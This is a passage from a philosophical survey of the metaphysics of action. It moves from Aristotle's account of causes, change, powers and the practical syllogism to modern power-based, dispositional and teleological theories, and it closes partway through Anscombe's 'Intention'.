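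Aristotle also asks which efficient cause best explains the effect. If the sculptor Polyclitus made a statue, we can say that a sculptor made it, that a man made it, or, if Polyclitus was pale, that a pale man made it. His being a sculptor explains why there is a statue, but his being pale doesn't. Likewise, a man builds a house because he is a builder, and he is a builder because he has learned the art of building. Aristotle concludes that the art is the prior cause.

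Aristotle counts the builder's art as a cause of the house because it explains why the man's work results in a house. This sounds odd to anyone who expects causes to be events, since the builder has his art even when asleep. Davidson thought that one event causes another however we describe them, whereas Aristotle wants the description that makes the effect intelligible and treats the others as incidental.

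Unlike Hume, who puts causes before their effects, Aristotle thinks that a particular cause, when actually at work, begins and stops together with its effect. For example, this man is building for exactly as long as this house is being built. He existed beforehand and may outlive the house, but when he isn't building, he is only able to build.

### Bricks on the way to being a house

Aristotle defines change as "the fulfilment of what exists potentially, in so far as it exists potentially", which is notoriously hard to understand. He means the definition to cover growth, movement from place to place, change in quality and coming into existence.

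Bricks lying in a yard are actually bricks and potentially a house. Their being bricks is a kind of fulfilment, but nothing is changing, which is why Aristotle adds "in so far as" to his definition of change. He makes the point with bronze, which is potentially a statue. Being bronze is not the same as having the potential to be a statue, and bronze that is merely being bronze is not changing.

He then asks what the fulfilment of the *buildable*, as buildable, could be. It must be either the house or the process of building it. Once the house exists, the bricks are no longer buildable, because they are already built. So the fulfilment must be the process of building.

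The definition would be circular if "fulfilment" meant the passage from potentially being something to actually being it, because that passage is itself a change. On a better reading, "fulfilment" means that a potential is being fully exercised. Bricks lying in the yard are potentially a house, but that potential is not being exercised. While the builder is laying them, it is fully exercised, though they are still only potentially a house. Once the last brick is in place, the potential has gone, because the bricks are now a house.

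On this reading, a change is real at every moment before it is complete. A builder who runs out of money halfway was still building a house, just as Mary was crossing the street before she turned back. This helps explain why modern defenders of processes admire Aristotle. He calls change an incomplete kind of actuality, "hard to grasp, but not incapable of existing".

### Where does the teaching happen?

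When a teacher teaches a pupil a proof, it is natural to think that something happens in the teacher and then something happens in the pupil. Aristotle argues that there is only one change:

1. If teaching and learning were two changes, either the teaching would be in the teacher and the learning in the pupil, or both would be in the pupil.
2. If the teaching were a change in the teacher, either everything that causes a change would itself have to change, or something could have a change in it without changing.
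3. If both were in the pupil, he would undergo two changes at once towards a single result, which is impossible.
4. So there is one change, and it takes place in the pupil.

The second step depends on Aristotle's view that something can cause a change without changing. He grants that a physical thing that acts by contact is also acted on. The teacher's lips move and she may get tired. But her teaching does not consist in these changes, since they could also occur if she talked to a sleeping pupil and taught him nothing.

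Aristotle holds that teaching and learning are one change in the pupil, described in two ways that have different definitions. The change exercises both the pupil's ability to learn and the teacher's ability to teach him. To the objection that the teacher must then learn everything she teaches, Aristotle replies that the road from Thebes to Athens is the same as the road from Athens to Thebes, but travelling it in one direction is different from travelling it in the other.

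If teaching and learning are one change, as Aristotle holds, the teaching can't cause the learning in Hume's sense, because Hume requires cause and effect to be distinct. For Aristotle, the cause is the teacher, in virtue of what she knows. Similarly, when Mary moves her finger, her moving it and its moving would be one change, in the finger, and she would be its cause. Alvarez and Hyman also make the agent the cause of her finger's moving, but they deny that her action is an event, while Aristotle identifies it with the change she brings about.

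The account suits builders and teachers, who work for as long as the change goes on. A harder case is Davidson's queen, who pours the poison and leaves, and the king dies later. If her killing him is a change in the king, it seems to continue while she is asleep. An Aristotelian could answer that the queen stopped acting once she had poured the poison, and that the poison then exercises its own power on the king. But in that case the killing is no longer simply the exercise of her power in him, and we still need to explain why the death is her doing.

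### Why a doctor can also poison

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle defines an active power as a source of change in another thing, or in the thing itself considered as other. A doctor who treats himself fits the last clause, because he acts as a doctor and is acted on as a patient. Aristotle also describes passive powers, which belong to the thing that changes. Fire burns oily things but not everything, so the oil partly explains the burning.

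Aristotle divides active powers into those that involve reason and those that don't. Heat can only make things hot, but medical knowledge can produce health or disease. He thinks this is because the same account explains both health and its absence, so a doctor who knows what keeps a patient well also knows what to take away to make him ill. But medicine is primarily about health, and it covers disease only as the lack of health.

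These two kinds of power come into operation differently. Fire has to burn dry wood when they meet in the right conditions, but a doctor who meets a patient doesn't have to do anything. If her power worked as fire's does, Aristotle argues, she would have to heal the patient and make him ill at the same time, which is impossible. So something else must determine which she does, and he says it is "desire or will", in W. D. Ross's translation. "Will" here translates *prohairesis*, which translators of Aristotle's ethics usually render as "choice".

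Aristotle says that someone with a rational power, such as the doctor, *must* exercise it when she decisively desires to do what it is a power to do and is in the circumstances in which she has that power. He sees no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because the power is only a power to act under certain conditions, and these already exclude hindrances. If she wants to do two incompatible things at once, she won't do both, because she has no power to do both together.

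Aristotle's rational powers are powers for opposites, such as healing and harming. Modern defenders of two-way powers want to claim that a doctor with a settled desire to heal could equally well have refrained in exactly the same circumstances, but Aristotle doesn't claim this. His argument is also incomplete, because it shows only that knowledge of medicine doesn't settle what the doctor does with it. Further argument is needed to show that only desire or choice could.

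We can now more easily distinguish the sleeper whose arm jerks from Mary, because no desire or choice determines that his arm will jerk. But the distinction can't depend on rational powers alone, because a thirsty dog that trots to its bowl has none, and its trotting isn't like a jerk either. Aristotle's account of how animals move themselves has to cover both Mary and the dog.

### Building and seeing

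Aristotle distinguishes two sorts of doing, and the distinction affects what counts as an action. Building, learning and slimming aim at something beyond themselves and stop when they reach it, so he calls them movements, or changes. Someone who is building a house, for example, hasn't yet built it. Seeing already contains its end and could go on indefinitely, so he calls it an actuality. Someone who is seeing a house has already seen it, and Aristotle says the same of thinking, understanding and living well. In this passage he counts something as an action, or at least a complete one, only if it contains its end.

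Aristotle lists walking among the changes and claims that nobody is walking and has walked at the same time. This is true if "walking" is short for walking *somewhere*, as when Mary crosses the street, but it seems false if she is just strolling.

There is reason to be careful with the passage, since one of the two main branches of the manuscripts lacks it. Myles Burnyeat argued in 2008 that Aristotle wrote it, but not for this part of the *Metaphysics*. It also fits badly with its context. Earlier in the same chapter, Aristotle's first example of something actual is a man building, as opposed to merely being able to build. The distinction doesn't depend on the passage, because Aristotle draws a similar one in his ethics when he compares pleasure with seeing. But it would be rash to conclude from these lines that he thought building a house was not an action, since elsewhere he counts making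 a coat as one.

### What moves an animal?

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle identifies three factors in an animal's movement: the good it is after, which it must be able to bring about by acting; its capacity for desire; and the animal itself. The good moves the animal without being moved itself. For example, walking for the sake of health doesn't change health. Desire also moves the animal, but it is itself moved, because the good arouses it.

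According to Aristotle, a good can move an animal even though it doesn't exist yet, because the animal thinks of it or imagines it. For this, it need only *seem* good. Klaus Corcilius, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), takes this to mean that the unmoved mover is strictly the animal's awareness of the object, not the object itself, though others disagree. If Corcilius is right, the end has its effect through something that happens in the animal.

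Aristotle, like Hume after him, holds that thought never produces movement without desire, while desire can produce movement against a person's better judgement. But he counts rational wishes as desires, so he doesn't have to describe every conflict with appetite as one passion opposing another.

Aristotle also tries to explain how desire moves a body. In *On the Motion of Animals* he compares an animal to an automatic puppet in which a tiny movement releases levers, corresponding to bones, that strike twisted strings, corresponding to tendons. A slight change near the heart can produce large effects in the limbs, just as shifting a rudder slightly swings a ship's prow. In Corcilius's reconstruction, seeing something pleasant or painful heats or chills the body, which is the bodily side of desire. This makes a gas around the heart expand or contract, turning heat into mechanical force that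 works the tendons. The physiology is wrong, but it shows that Aristotle expected desires to work through bodily mechanisms.

### A conclusion that is an action

In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle explains why thinking is sometimes followed by action and sometimes not. He compares acting to drawing a conclusion. Someone who grasps two premises about geometry immediately grasps the conclusion. When the premises concern what is good and what is possible, the conclusion is an action. In his example, the premise "I want to drink" comes from appetite, the premise that this is drink comes from the senses or the mind, and the person drinks straight away.

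Aristotle's longer example involves a coat. I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. If making the coat first requires something else, and that requires another thing, I begin with the last thing my reasoning reaches. He says that the action follows if nothing prevents it, and that we don't dwell on obvious premises such as "I am a man".

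Philosophers call this the practical syllogism, though Aristotle didn't use the term. They have long disagreed about how an action can be a conclusion, since "I must make a coat" looks like a thought, and someone might think it without acting. The verb in Aristotle's key sentence can mean either that the conclusion *is* the action or that it *becomes* the action. On the first reading, acting completes the reasoning, an idea that appealed to Anscombe, while on the second, the reasoning produces the action.

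Corcilius favours a causal reading. He denies that Aristotle is describing deliberation, because the treatise is about all animals that move themselves, including insects. The syllogism illustrates what triggers movement in every case. Desire and the awareness of something desirable within reach play the role of the premises, and together they make the animal move. Deliberation matters only in some human cases, where a person has to work out what is within reach. This reading fits the example of the drink well. It fits the coat example less well, because there each step gives the man a reason for the next, and we can't explain why he is cutting cloth without those reasons.

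Corcilius's reading also explains why Mary phoned at six. Her wish to please her mother was not enough to move her while she was busy with something else. She acted when she saw the phone and thought she could call at once. But if she had also seen the phone at five without calling, Aristotle would have to say that her desire was not yet decisive, and he gives no test of when a desire is decisive other than what she went on to do.

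### Choice starts the action, but isn't what it is for

In Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, choice is deliberate desire for things in our own power. A person who deliberates works back from an end to the means until he reaches something he himself can do, and then he desires to do it. Aristotle compares this to the kings in Homer, who announced to the people what they had chosen.

Aristotle explains most clearly how ends and efficient causes are related in a later passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, on practical thought. He says that choice is the origin of action, as its efficient cause and not its final cause. The origin of choice is desire together with "reasoning with a view to an end".

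On this account, Mary's choice to phone set her hand moving, and she made that choice because she wanted to please her mother and saw that phoning would do it. "Because she chose to" gives the efficient cause of the call, "to please her mother" gives its end, and neither explanation makes the other redundant. Philosophers who explain action by goals *instead of* causes therefore cannot easily claim Aristotle's support. If asked Davidson's question of why Mary phoned because of the birthday and not because of the car, Aristotle could reply that the choice that moved her came from reasoning about the birthday. That reply appeals to an efficient cause as well as an end.

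### Was Aristotle a causalist?

David Charles argued in *Aristotle's Philosophy of Action* (1984) that for Aristotle, desires are efficient causes of intentional actions, much as they are for Davidson, although Aristotle takes the actions to be processes. The passage on choice supports this reading, and so does the remark in *On the Motion of Animals* that desire is the "last or immediate cause of movement".

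Ursula Coope disagrees in "Aristotle on Action" (2007). She asks what makes my arm's going up a case of my raising it. A follower of Davidson would answer that my desires and beliefs caused it to go up in the right way. On Coope's reading, Aristotle's answer is that my arm's going up is itself the exercise of a certain causal power of mine. She draws on his treatment of teaching and learning. The pupil's learning from the teacher is the exercise of the teacher's power, so she doesn't first exercise that power and thereby cause him to learn. Likewise, exercising my power to raise my arm is not an earlier event that causes my arm to rise.

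Reece, in *Aristotle and Powers Theories of Action*, goes further: he thinks the efficient cause of an action is the agent, who moves herself by exercising a rational power. Her favourable attitudes are formal causes. They supply the pattern for what she does and are part of what makes it the kind of action it is, just as a house's form is part of what makes the building a house. This gives Mary's wanting to please her mother a role in her call without making it an efficient cause. But Aristotle says outright that choice is an efficient cause, and choice is a kind of desire, so Reece has to explain why that passage doesn't mean what it appears to.

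Passages in both of Aristotle's main ethical works support treating the agent as a cause. In *Choice and Moral Responsibility*, Bobzien (2014) cites a passage of the *Eudemian Ethics* for the view that a human being is the origin and efficient cause of his actions. She also notes that Aristotle there reserves "action" for beings that can reason, so toddlers and animals move themselves but don't act in this sense. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, shortly after calling choice the origin of action, he says that such an origin is a human being.

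Aristotle needn't have contradicted himself. He counts a man, a builder and the art of building as efficient causes of the same house. These causes are compatible, because the more precise ones explain what it is about the man that makes him able to build it. Similarly, Mary can cause her call, and do so in virtue of her choice. Aristotle was a causalist if causalism means only that desires and choices are among the efficient causes of what we do. But if it means that an action is an event that counts as an action because of a separate, earlier mental event, Coope has the better case. Nothing in Aristotle's account of teaching suggests that the exercise of a power is the effect of such an event, and he holds that causes actually at work are simultaneous with their effects.

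McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, traces the standard story back to Aristotle's remark that an action has its origin inside the agent. To answer the complaint that the story leaves out the agent, he adds Aristotle's view that the parts of a living thing have functions that serve the whole. When a footballer runs into the end zone, his team scores, because that is his job in the team. Similarly, McAdam argues, what a person's capacity for desire does counts as something she does, because its function is to direct her towards her good. Aristotle similarly compares the parts of an animal's body, once the soul is present in the heart, to officials in a well-governed city, who do their work without a king standing beside each of them. Both comparisons have a weakness, since footballers and officials are already agents and desires are not.

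Davidson's climber, who is so unnerved by his wish to drop his partner that his hands go slack, is a good test of these interpretations. Aristotle classes some movements that a thought produces without any desire for them, such as a pounding heart, as involuntary. Corcilius explains that such movements only pass through the animal's centre and don't start there. But the climber does want to let go, so the absence of a desire can't explain why his movement isn't an action. On Coope's reading, Aristotle could say that the climber's hands opened without his exercising his power to open them. This is surely correct, but it is informative only if we can tell when someone is exercising such a power without already knowing that he is acting.

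## Can powers and purposes do the work of mental causes today?

Modern philosophers who explain action by powers have to say when a person is exercising a power without just answering "when she acts". John Hyman starts from desires, and thinks we have misunderstood what kind of thing they are.

### The sleeping drug and the climber

Hyman's *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013), and a book he published two years later, treat desires as dispositions, like the solubility of sugar. Sugar is soluble even in a dry bowl, and it manifests its solubility by dissolving. Likewise, Mary wants to please her mother even while busy with something else. She manifests this desire by phoning her mother, and by feeling glad that her mother sounds happy. Hyman thinks Davidson and his opponents both accepted Hume's account of causation and so overlooked what dispositions contribute.

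A disposition can help to cause something without being manifested in it. In Hyman's example, a man takes a sleeping drug before driving. He gets drowsy, crashes and knocks himself out. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but not by sending him to sleep. The same distinction applies to Davidson's climber, whose hands go slack because his wish to drop his partner unnerves him:

1. The climber's desire to be rid of the weight is a disposition to do what he thinks will get rid of it.
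2. A disposition can have effects that don't manifest it, as the drug did.
3. The desire unnerved him, and this loosened his grip.
4. The loosening was an effect of his desire but didn't manifest it.
5. An intentional action manifests a desire, so he didn't let go intentionally.

The comparison with the drug is useful because it shows that deviance isn't unique to minds. But for the fourth step to work, we must already be able to tell a manifestation from a side effect. Buckareff (2016), reviewing Hyman's *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, says that Hyman leaves many details of his proposal open and denies that we can reduce the normal process to any particular kind of sequence of events.

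Hyman doesn't think he needs those details, because a desire causally explains its effects whether or not the causal route is deviant. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, answers that this misses the point. Suppose Schroeder mentions a half-hearted plan to go cycling, and his acquaintance describes the local bike shop's troubles. Schroeder then buys a bike there out of sympathy. His plan to go cycling helped cause the purchase, but wasn't his reason for it. Hyman can say that the purchase didn't *manifest* the plan, but we still need to know what manifesting it would involve.

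### How does the wind dry washing?

Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, does more to fill this gap. He points out that the wind can cause washing to be dry without drying it, for example by blowing open a window that hits the button of a tumble dryer. For the wind to dry the washing, the washing must become dry as part of a process in which the wind's own power to dry things operates. We can recognise this process by its typical results: the washing gets drier the longer it hangs in the wind and the stronger the wind is.

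Stout thinks that intentional action also has typical results. Roughly, someone brings about a result intentionally if and only if the result belongs to the working of a mechanism that

- is her own, and
- typically produces what *should* happen for her to get that result, according to some version of practical rationality.

A version of practical rationality is a way of working out what to do, and it may include a foolish goal or a false assumption. If Mary wrongly assumes that there is a banana in the kitchen, then, given that assumption, she should still go there if she wants one.

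This explains the climber's case better than the word "manifestation" alone does. Suppose he could have released the rope only by squeezing a lever. A mechanism of Stout's kind would then have tightened his hand, but fright would still have loosened it. The test resembles the sensitivity condition that causalists have proposed, and Stout says that he and they are looking for the same thing. But he applies the test to the process under way rather than to a link between two events.

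Stout's account leaves two things unexplained. The first is what it takes for a result to *belong* to a process. Stout admits that until someone explains this, we can't be sure that new deviant cases won't turn up. The second is what makes a mechanism the agent's own. In an example from Robert Audi, Tom intends to look at his watch, and Ann, who controls his body by pressing buttons, makes him do exactly that. The purposive mechanism at work is Ann's, not Tom's. Stout regards this as unfinished work rather than an objection. Causalists had the same difficulty with the neurophysiologist who moves her patient's arm, and appealing to powers hasn't removed it.

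### More than an "if"

The simple conditional analysis treats talk of powers as shorthand for talk of what would happen. On this analysis, sugar is soluble just in case it would dissolve if someone put it in water. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* lists several people who have offered counterexamples that many philosophers regard as decisive.

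C. B. Martin's best-known case is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but until then the wire has no power to supply any. In the opposite kind of case, a glass wrapped in thick packing is fragile even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it. Similarly, Mary may want to phone her mother even though, given the chance, she would lose her nerve and not phone. Her desire is a power she has now, whether or not she ever acts on it.

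It is also hard to say what the "if" should contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being put into water seems to trigger solubility, but that it is less obvious what counts as manifesting fragility. Shattering does, but it is unclear whether splintering does. Barbara Vetter's *Potentiality* (2015) therefore drops the trigger and defines a potentiality only by what it is a potentiality *to do*. Fragility is a potentiality to break, which everything breakable has to some degree, and we call things fragile when they have enough of it. This suits desires, since no single trigger makes people act on them. But a desire must be more than a potentiality to act, because Mary has the potentiality to phone a complete stranger without wanting to.

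Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum supply the missing push in *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011). They hold that a power *tends* towards its manifestation without making it inevitable, and they represent powers as arrows with a direction and a strength. An effect occurs when the combined arrows reach a threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, let Mary's wish to please her mother push her towards phoning with a strength of 4, and her wish to borrow the car with a strength of 2. Her dislike of long calls pushes the other way with a strength of 1. The total is

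4 + 2 − 1 = 5

If the threshold is 3, she phones. On this model, a desire can be a real cause without an exceptionless law, since a headache on another evening might bring the total below 3.

But it doesn't answer Davidson's question. Both wishes push Mary towards phoning, though by hypothesis she phoned only because of the birthday. A defender of the model has to say that the wish for the car was present but played no part in her phoning. We then still need to know what makes her act on one wish and not the other.

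### Does a power explain anything?

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have used the joke to dismiss powers.

The joke works because the question was about the power itself. If we ask instead why Jones fell asleep, the answer that he had taken opium and that opium is soporific tells us something, since he might just have been tired. Schroeder and Stout both accept this, although they disagree about Hyman's view. Stout adds that mentioning the power only begins the explanation, which must also say what the power's typical results are. He agrees that mentioning the power doesn't tell us *how* opium works.

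Building on Ryle's point about the brittle glass, Schroeder makes a better objection, that an explanation by a disposition may be informative without being causal. If we say that a vase broke because it was made of glass, we mention a causal condition, but that condition is the material underlying the vase's fragility, not the fragility itself. Nobody knows what material underlies politeness or stinginess, so there we can't point to the cause we are supposed to be describing.

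Mumford and Anjum would reply that glass is nothing but a cluster of powers, so it contains no powerless material that could be the cause instead. Hyman does not need such a broad claim about nature. If the glass had been less fragile, the same knock might not have broken it, and on Woodward's account of causation this is enough to make fragility causally relevant. Schroeder may say, as Steward would, that being causally relevant is not the same as being a cause.

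Schroeder also doubts that desires are dispositions. People pass the salt when a neighbour at dinner asks for it, whether or not they are obliging by nature. A stingy man may one day give a beggar £50. Schroeder argues that saying he had a generous disposition for two minutes adds nothing, because we mention a disposition to fit an action into a regular pattern. Similarly, if a storm blows down a fence, we learn nothing more from hearing that the fence was such that the storm would blow it down.

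This is right if the gift is our only evidence of the desire. But a short-lived disposition can have several signs. A wet road may be slippery for only an hour, but we can tell that it is slippery without waiting for a crash. If the stingy man would have crossed the street to reach the beggar, and would have been annoyed to find his wallet empty, then his desire to help is more than the fact that he gave.

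Desires may differ from solubility here. A lump of sugar can be soluble without ever having dissolved or shown any other sign of it. Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, asks whether desires differ from inanimate dispositions in a way that matters for causal explanation. In a passage that Atheist Ethicist's *Desires 2008* (2018) quotes, she claims that someone has a desire at a given time only if it has already been manifested in some way by then, though not necessarily in an action. If she is right, we can't conclude that desires cause actions just because dispositions in general cause their manifestations.

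### A power to hold back

Other philosophers locate the distinctive power in the agent rather than in her desires. When Mary reaches for the light switch, she can flip it or leave it alone. A sleeper whose jerking arm knocks over a lamp is also a substance that causes something, but he has no such choice. Steward, Lowe and Alvarez all describe agency, or the will, as a two-way power, which an agent can exercise or refrain from exercising in the same circumstances. This is a stronger idea than Aristotle's, in which rational powers are powers for opposites. Lowe thinks we exercise the will in the light of reasons, but that our reasons don't cause us to do so.

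Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that action in this sense is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens:

1. To act is to settle some question that was open until then, such as whether one's arm will move.
2. If determinism is true, earlier events have already settled all such questions.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts, and neither does any animal.

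Mayr (2022) rejects the argument in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*. Suppose bank robbers threaten a clerk so terribly that he can't help opening the safe. The threats make it inevitable that the safe will open, but only by making it inevitable that *he* will open it. If he weren't there, it might stay shut. By contrast, if the robbers had already started the lock opening themselves, the clerk would have nothing to contribute.

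Mayr thinks that whether something is passive depends on the source of the change, not on whether the change was inevitable. Someone who catches a virus is passive because the crucial factors lie outside her. On his view, something is active to the extent that the effect might not have occurred if the thing had been different and its surroundings the same, and might still have occurred if the surroundings had been different.

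This definition also covers magnets. If an electric current magnetises a piece of iron, which then attracts a nail, the iron is active although everything it does is inevitable. So Mayr needs something else to distinguish agents, and he finds it in Steward's book. She says that we settle even movements we don't consciously start, because we can stop or redirect them. Mayr replies that someone can have this ability even if determinism is true, as long as her intervening would change what happens. Mary would have pulled her hand back if the switch had sparked, while the sleeper's arm would have jerked anyway. That seems enough to distinguish them, but it isn't a two-way power as Steward understands it, because a spark changes the circumstances.

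### Actions nobody could have avoided

Harry Frankfurt devised a kind of case that tests two-way powers more directly. Suppose Ann wants Tom to look at his watch, and will take over his brain only if he is not about to decide to look. He decides to look for reasons of his own, so she does nothing. Tom would have looked at his watch either way, yet he plainly acted.

Alvarez answered cases of this kind in a 2009 paper by arguing that if Ann had taken over, the movement of Tom's head wouldn't have been Tom's action. So he could have avoided *acting*, though he couldn't have avoided his eyes turning to his watch. This is a good reply for anyone who agrees that a movement Ann produces isn't Tom's action.

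Martin Luther is supposed to have said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Mayr asks us to assume that this was literally true, because of Luther's character. Perhaps Luther then deserves neither praise nor blame, but it is hard to believe that he didn't act. His character made it necessary for him to *act* in that way. Steward could say that he still settled the details, such as when to speak and in what words. But standing firm was also something he did, and by assumption he couldn't refrain from it. The case suggests that two-way powers, which are powers to act or refrain, matter for some kinds of freedom but aren't always required for action.

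Kim Frost raises a different problem for two-way powers in "What Could a Two-Way Power Be?" (2020). Either one description covers everything such a power does, or none does. If we describe Mary's power as a power to settle whether the switch moves, it has one kind of exercise, as solubility does, and is therefore a one-way power. If we can't find such a description, she seems to have two ordinary powers, one to flip the switch and one to leave it alone.

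A defender can reply that a mere pair of powers leaves out Mary's control over which of them she exercises. That is true, but the defender still has to explain what this control is. If Mary's desires determine which power she exercises, we are close to the causal theory again. If nothing determines this, she resembles a radioactive atom, which may or may not decay in the same circumstances and isn't an agent. Lowe would say that she differs from the atom because she responds to reasons. He may be right, but then her responsiveness to reasons, not the two-way power, separates actions from chance events.

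### Why is the cat crouching?

Charles Taylor and Scott Sehon think that we understand behaviour by its purpose, and that no account of its causes can replace this understanding. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), which Stout quotes, Taylor says that explaining an event teleologically means showing that it depended on "that event's being required for some end".

Anscombe describes a cat that crouches and slinks along with its eye on a bird. On Taylor's account, the cat crouches because catching the bird requires crouching. If the bird hops to the left, the cat turns, because catching the bird now requires turning.

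Taylor's explanation appeals to a fact about the present, that the situation requires crouching *now* if the cat is to catch the bird. People sometimes object that the future catch would have to cause the crouching backwards in time, but the present fact holds even if the bird flies away a moment later and the cat catches nothing. The purpose also gives us a standard by which the cat has failed, which a list of its movements wouldn't.

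The definition needs an amendment for mistakes. If Mary flips the switch to turn on the light during a power cut, it won't work, so we have to say that flipping it was the thing to do given what she believed. A causalist will claim that the belief is then a cause. In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Sehon denies this. He thinks we find out someone's purpose by looking for a goal that is worth having from her point of view, and for which her behaviour is appropriate given her beliefs. Those beliefs help us judge what would be appropriate, but the explanation doesn't treat them as causes.

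Mary's belief can play that role in our reasoning and still be one of the causes of her movement, so Sehon's account of how we interpret people doesn't refute causalism. To show that purposes are irreducible, he also has to resist attempts to explain what a purpose *is* in causal terms.

### A jay that has learned its lesson

Larry Wright made a simple attempt in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). On his account, a creature does *B* for the sake of *G* when:

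1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs *because* it tends to bring about *G*.

No future event is doing any causing here. The tendency exists already, and creatures often behave in a certain way because such behaviour has paid off before. Dretske, who distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, shows how this can work with the example of a jay that eats a monarch butterfly:

1. When the jay sees the butterfly's markings, its brain goes into a certain state, which we can call *C*.
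2. The butterfly is poisonous, and the jay vomits.
3. As a result, the jay's brain changes, so that *C* now makes it leave such butterflies alone.
4. The next day it sees similar markings, goes into *C*, and leaves the butterfly alone.

The sight of the butterfly triggers the jay's behaviour on the second day. But *C* leads to avoidance rather than pecking because *C* went with poisonous butterflies in the past, which is why we can say that the jay holds off *in order to* avoid poison. If the second butterfly is a harmless lookalike, the jay avoids no poison by leaving it, but its purpose is the same, because its purpose depends on what happened the day before.

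Ruth Millikan gives natural selection a similar role in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A thing's proper function is, roughly, what its ancestors did that explains why they were copied. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their proper function, because the few that succeeded explain why there are sperm today. Her appeal to copying also answers Christopher Boorse's objection to Wright. A hornet in a woodshed frightens the farmer so much that he never goes in to kill it. The hornet remains there because it scares him off, but it isn't there *in order to* scare him. Nothing has copied this hornet because of its effect on farmers, so on Millikan's account scaring him isn't its proper function.

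These accounts work well for jays and sperm, but people's goals are harder to explain because many of them are new. For example, none of Mary's ancestors benefited from phoning her mother, and Mary may never have done it before. Millikan answers that the general mechanism for forming desires was selected because desires often lead to their own fulfilment, and that each new desire gets its purpose from this mechanism. This answer is reasonable, but it means that Mary's desire supplies the particular goal, much as causalists say.

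Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of himself that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. If Swampman reached for a light switch, most people would say that it wanted some light. Millikan has to deny this, because Swampman has no history of selection or learning. She accepts the consequence and says that a theory of purposes needn't fit our intuitions about impossible-looking accidents. Sehon can use the case to argue that we judge purposes by whether behaviour makes sense, not by where it came from. But Swampman's present brain states would still cause its movements. So even if the case refutes the appeal to history, it doesn't show that purposes are independent of causes altogether.

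### Who actually rejects mental causes?

Few of these philosophers deny that the mind makes a causal difference to what the body does. Hyman says that explanations by desire are both causal and teleological. Dretske, Millikan and McAdam all keep mental causes, and Dretske and Millikan use history to explain what those causes are for. But Hyman and Stout reject the picture of the mind as a series of events between perception and movement. Stout thinks a mental state is the way a person's mechanisms turn what she perceives into what she does, so it is not a link in a chain, just as a dryer's setting is not a stage in the drying.

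Stout reads Ryle and Melden in the same way. Melden denied that a motive is "some other event" that brings the action about, but he and Ryle used "causal" only for explanations that cite an earlier event. If we use the word more widely, they may not disagree with Hyman.

Steward, too, objects mainly to the chain, since she thinks that animals cause their movements and that their mental states are causally relevant. Lowe goes further and denies that reasons cause our choices, but he thinks we move our bodies by choosing.

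The remaining two, Sehon and Schroeder, deny that giving someone's reason is giving a cause. Even Schroeder allows that a desire in the ordinary sense can be one of the causes of an action, as when a man passes the salt eagerly because he hopes to borrow money. But he objects to inventing such a desire for everyone who passes the salt. He thinks a person's reason is whatever she can sincerely give when someone asks why she is doing something, and she can answer without tracing any causes.

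## Is an action made intentional by what the agent knows she is doing?

Anscombe anticipated Schroeder's idea that a person's reason is whatever she can sincerely give when asked why she is doing something. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies.

Speaks distinguishes three senses of the question "Why?" It can ask for evidence, as when someone says that the cafeteria is serving chips and, when asked why, mentions the sign outside. It can ask for a cause, as when the lights have gone out because of a blown fuse. It can also ask for a reason for acting, as when a student has walked out of a lecture because he needed coffee. Anscombe means this third sense. But we may not understand "reason for acting" unless we already understand intentional action, so she describes what people say when the question doesn't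 apply.

### Turning the question away

One such answer is "I didn't know I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, describes someone who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, he can only be surprised. If she asks why he is spraying the lawn, he can say that he wants to kill the weeds. So he is intentionally spraying the lawn, but not intentionally spraying grass killer.

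The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements. "Involuntary" is as hard to define as "intentional", so Anscombe picks out one class of these movements by how we know about them. For example, your body sometimes jerks as you fall asleep. You know without observation that it jerked, but you don't know the cause that way.

The question also does not apply when the honest answer gives only evidence or a cause. A student who says "I'm going to fail this exam" is making a prediction if she explains that she has failed all the others, but expressing an intention if she explains that she wants to annoy her parents.

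"For no particular reason" answers the question "Why did you do it?", just as "None" answers the question of how much money you have in your pocket. "I don't know why I did it" is a borderline case, and Anscombe calls such actions voluntary but not intentional.

Speaks thinks that ignorance of what one is doing can't be quite the right test for unintentional action. Suppose a machine moves a patient's arm in circles and she sees this in a mirror. She knows that her arm is going round, but she isn't moving it on purpose. She lacks knowledge of the movement that doesn't depend on observation.

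### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a poison that, as the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* quotes her, has effects that are "unnoticeable until they can no longer be cured". The people in the house lead a murderous government, and the man knows about the poison and wants them dead. Four descriptions of what he is doing are true:

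- A. He is moving his arm up and down.
- B. He is operating the pump.
- C. He is replenishing the water supply.
- D. He is poisoning the inhabitants.

If we ask the man why he is doing A, he can answer with B, and so on down the list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an answer is often a further description of the same action. For Anscombe there is only one action, because in these circumstances moving his arm up and down *is* operating the pump, and operating the pump is replenishing the supply. Each description takes in more of his surroundings than the one before, and gives an end to which the one before is a means. We can say he has four intentions, or one intention, to poison the inhabitants, which includes the other three.

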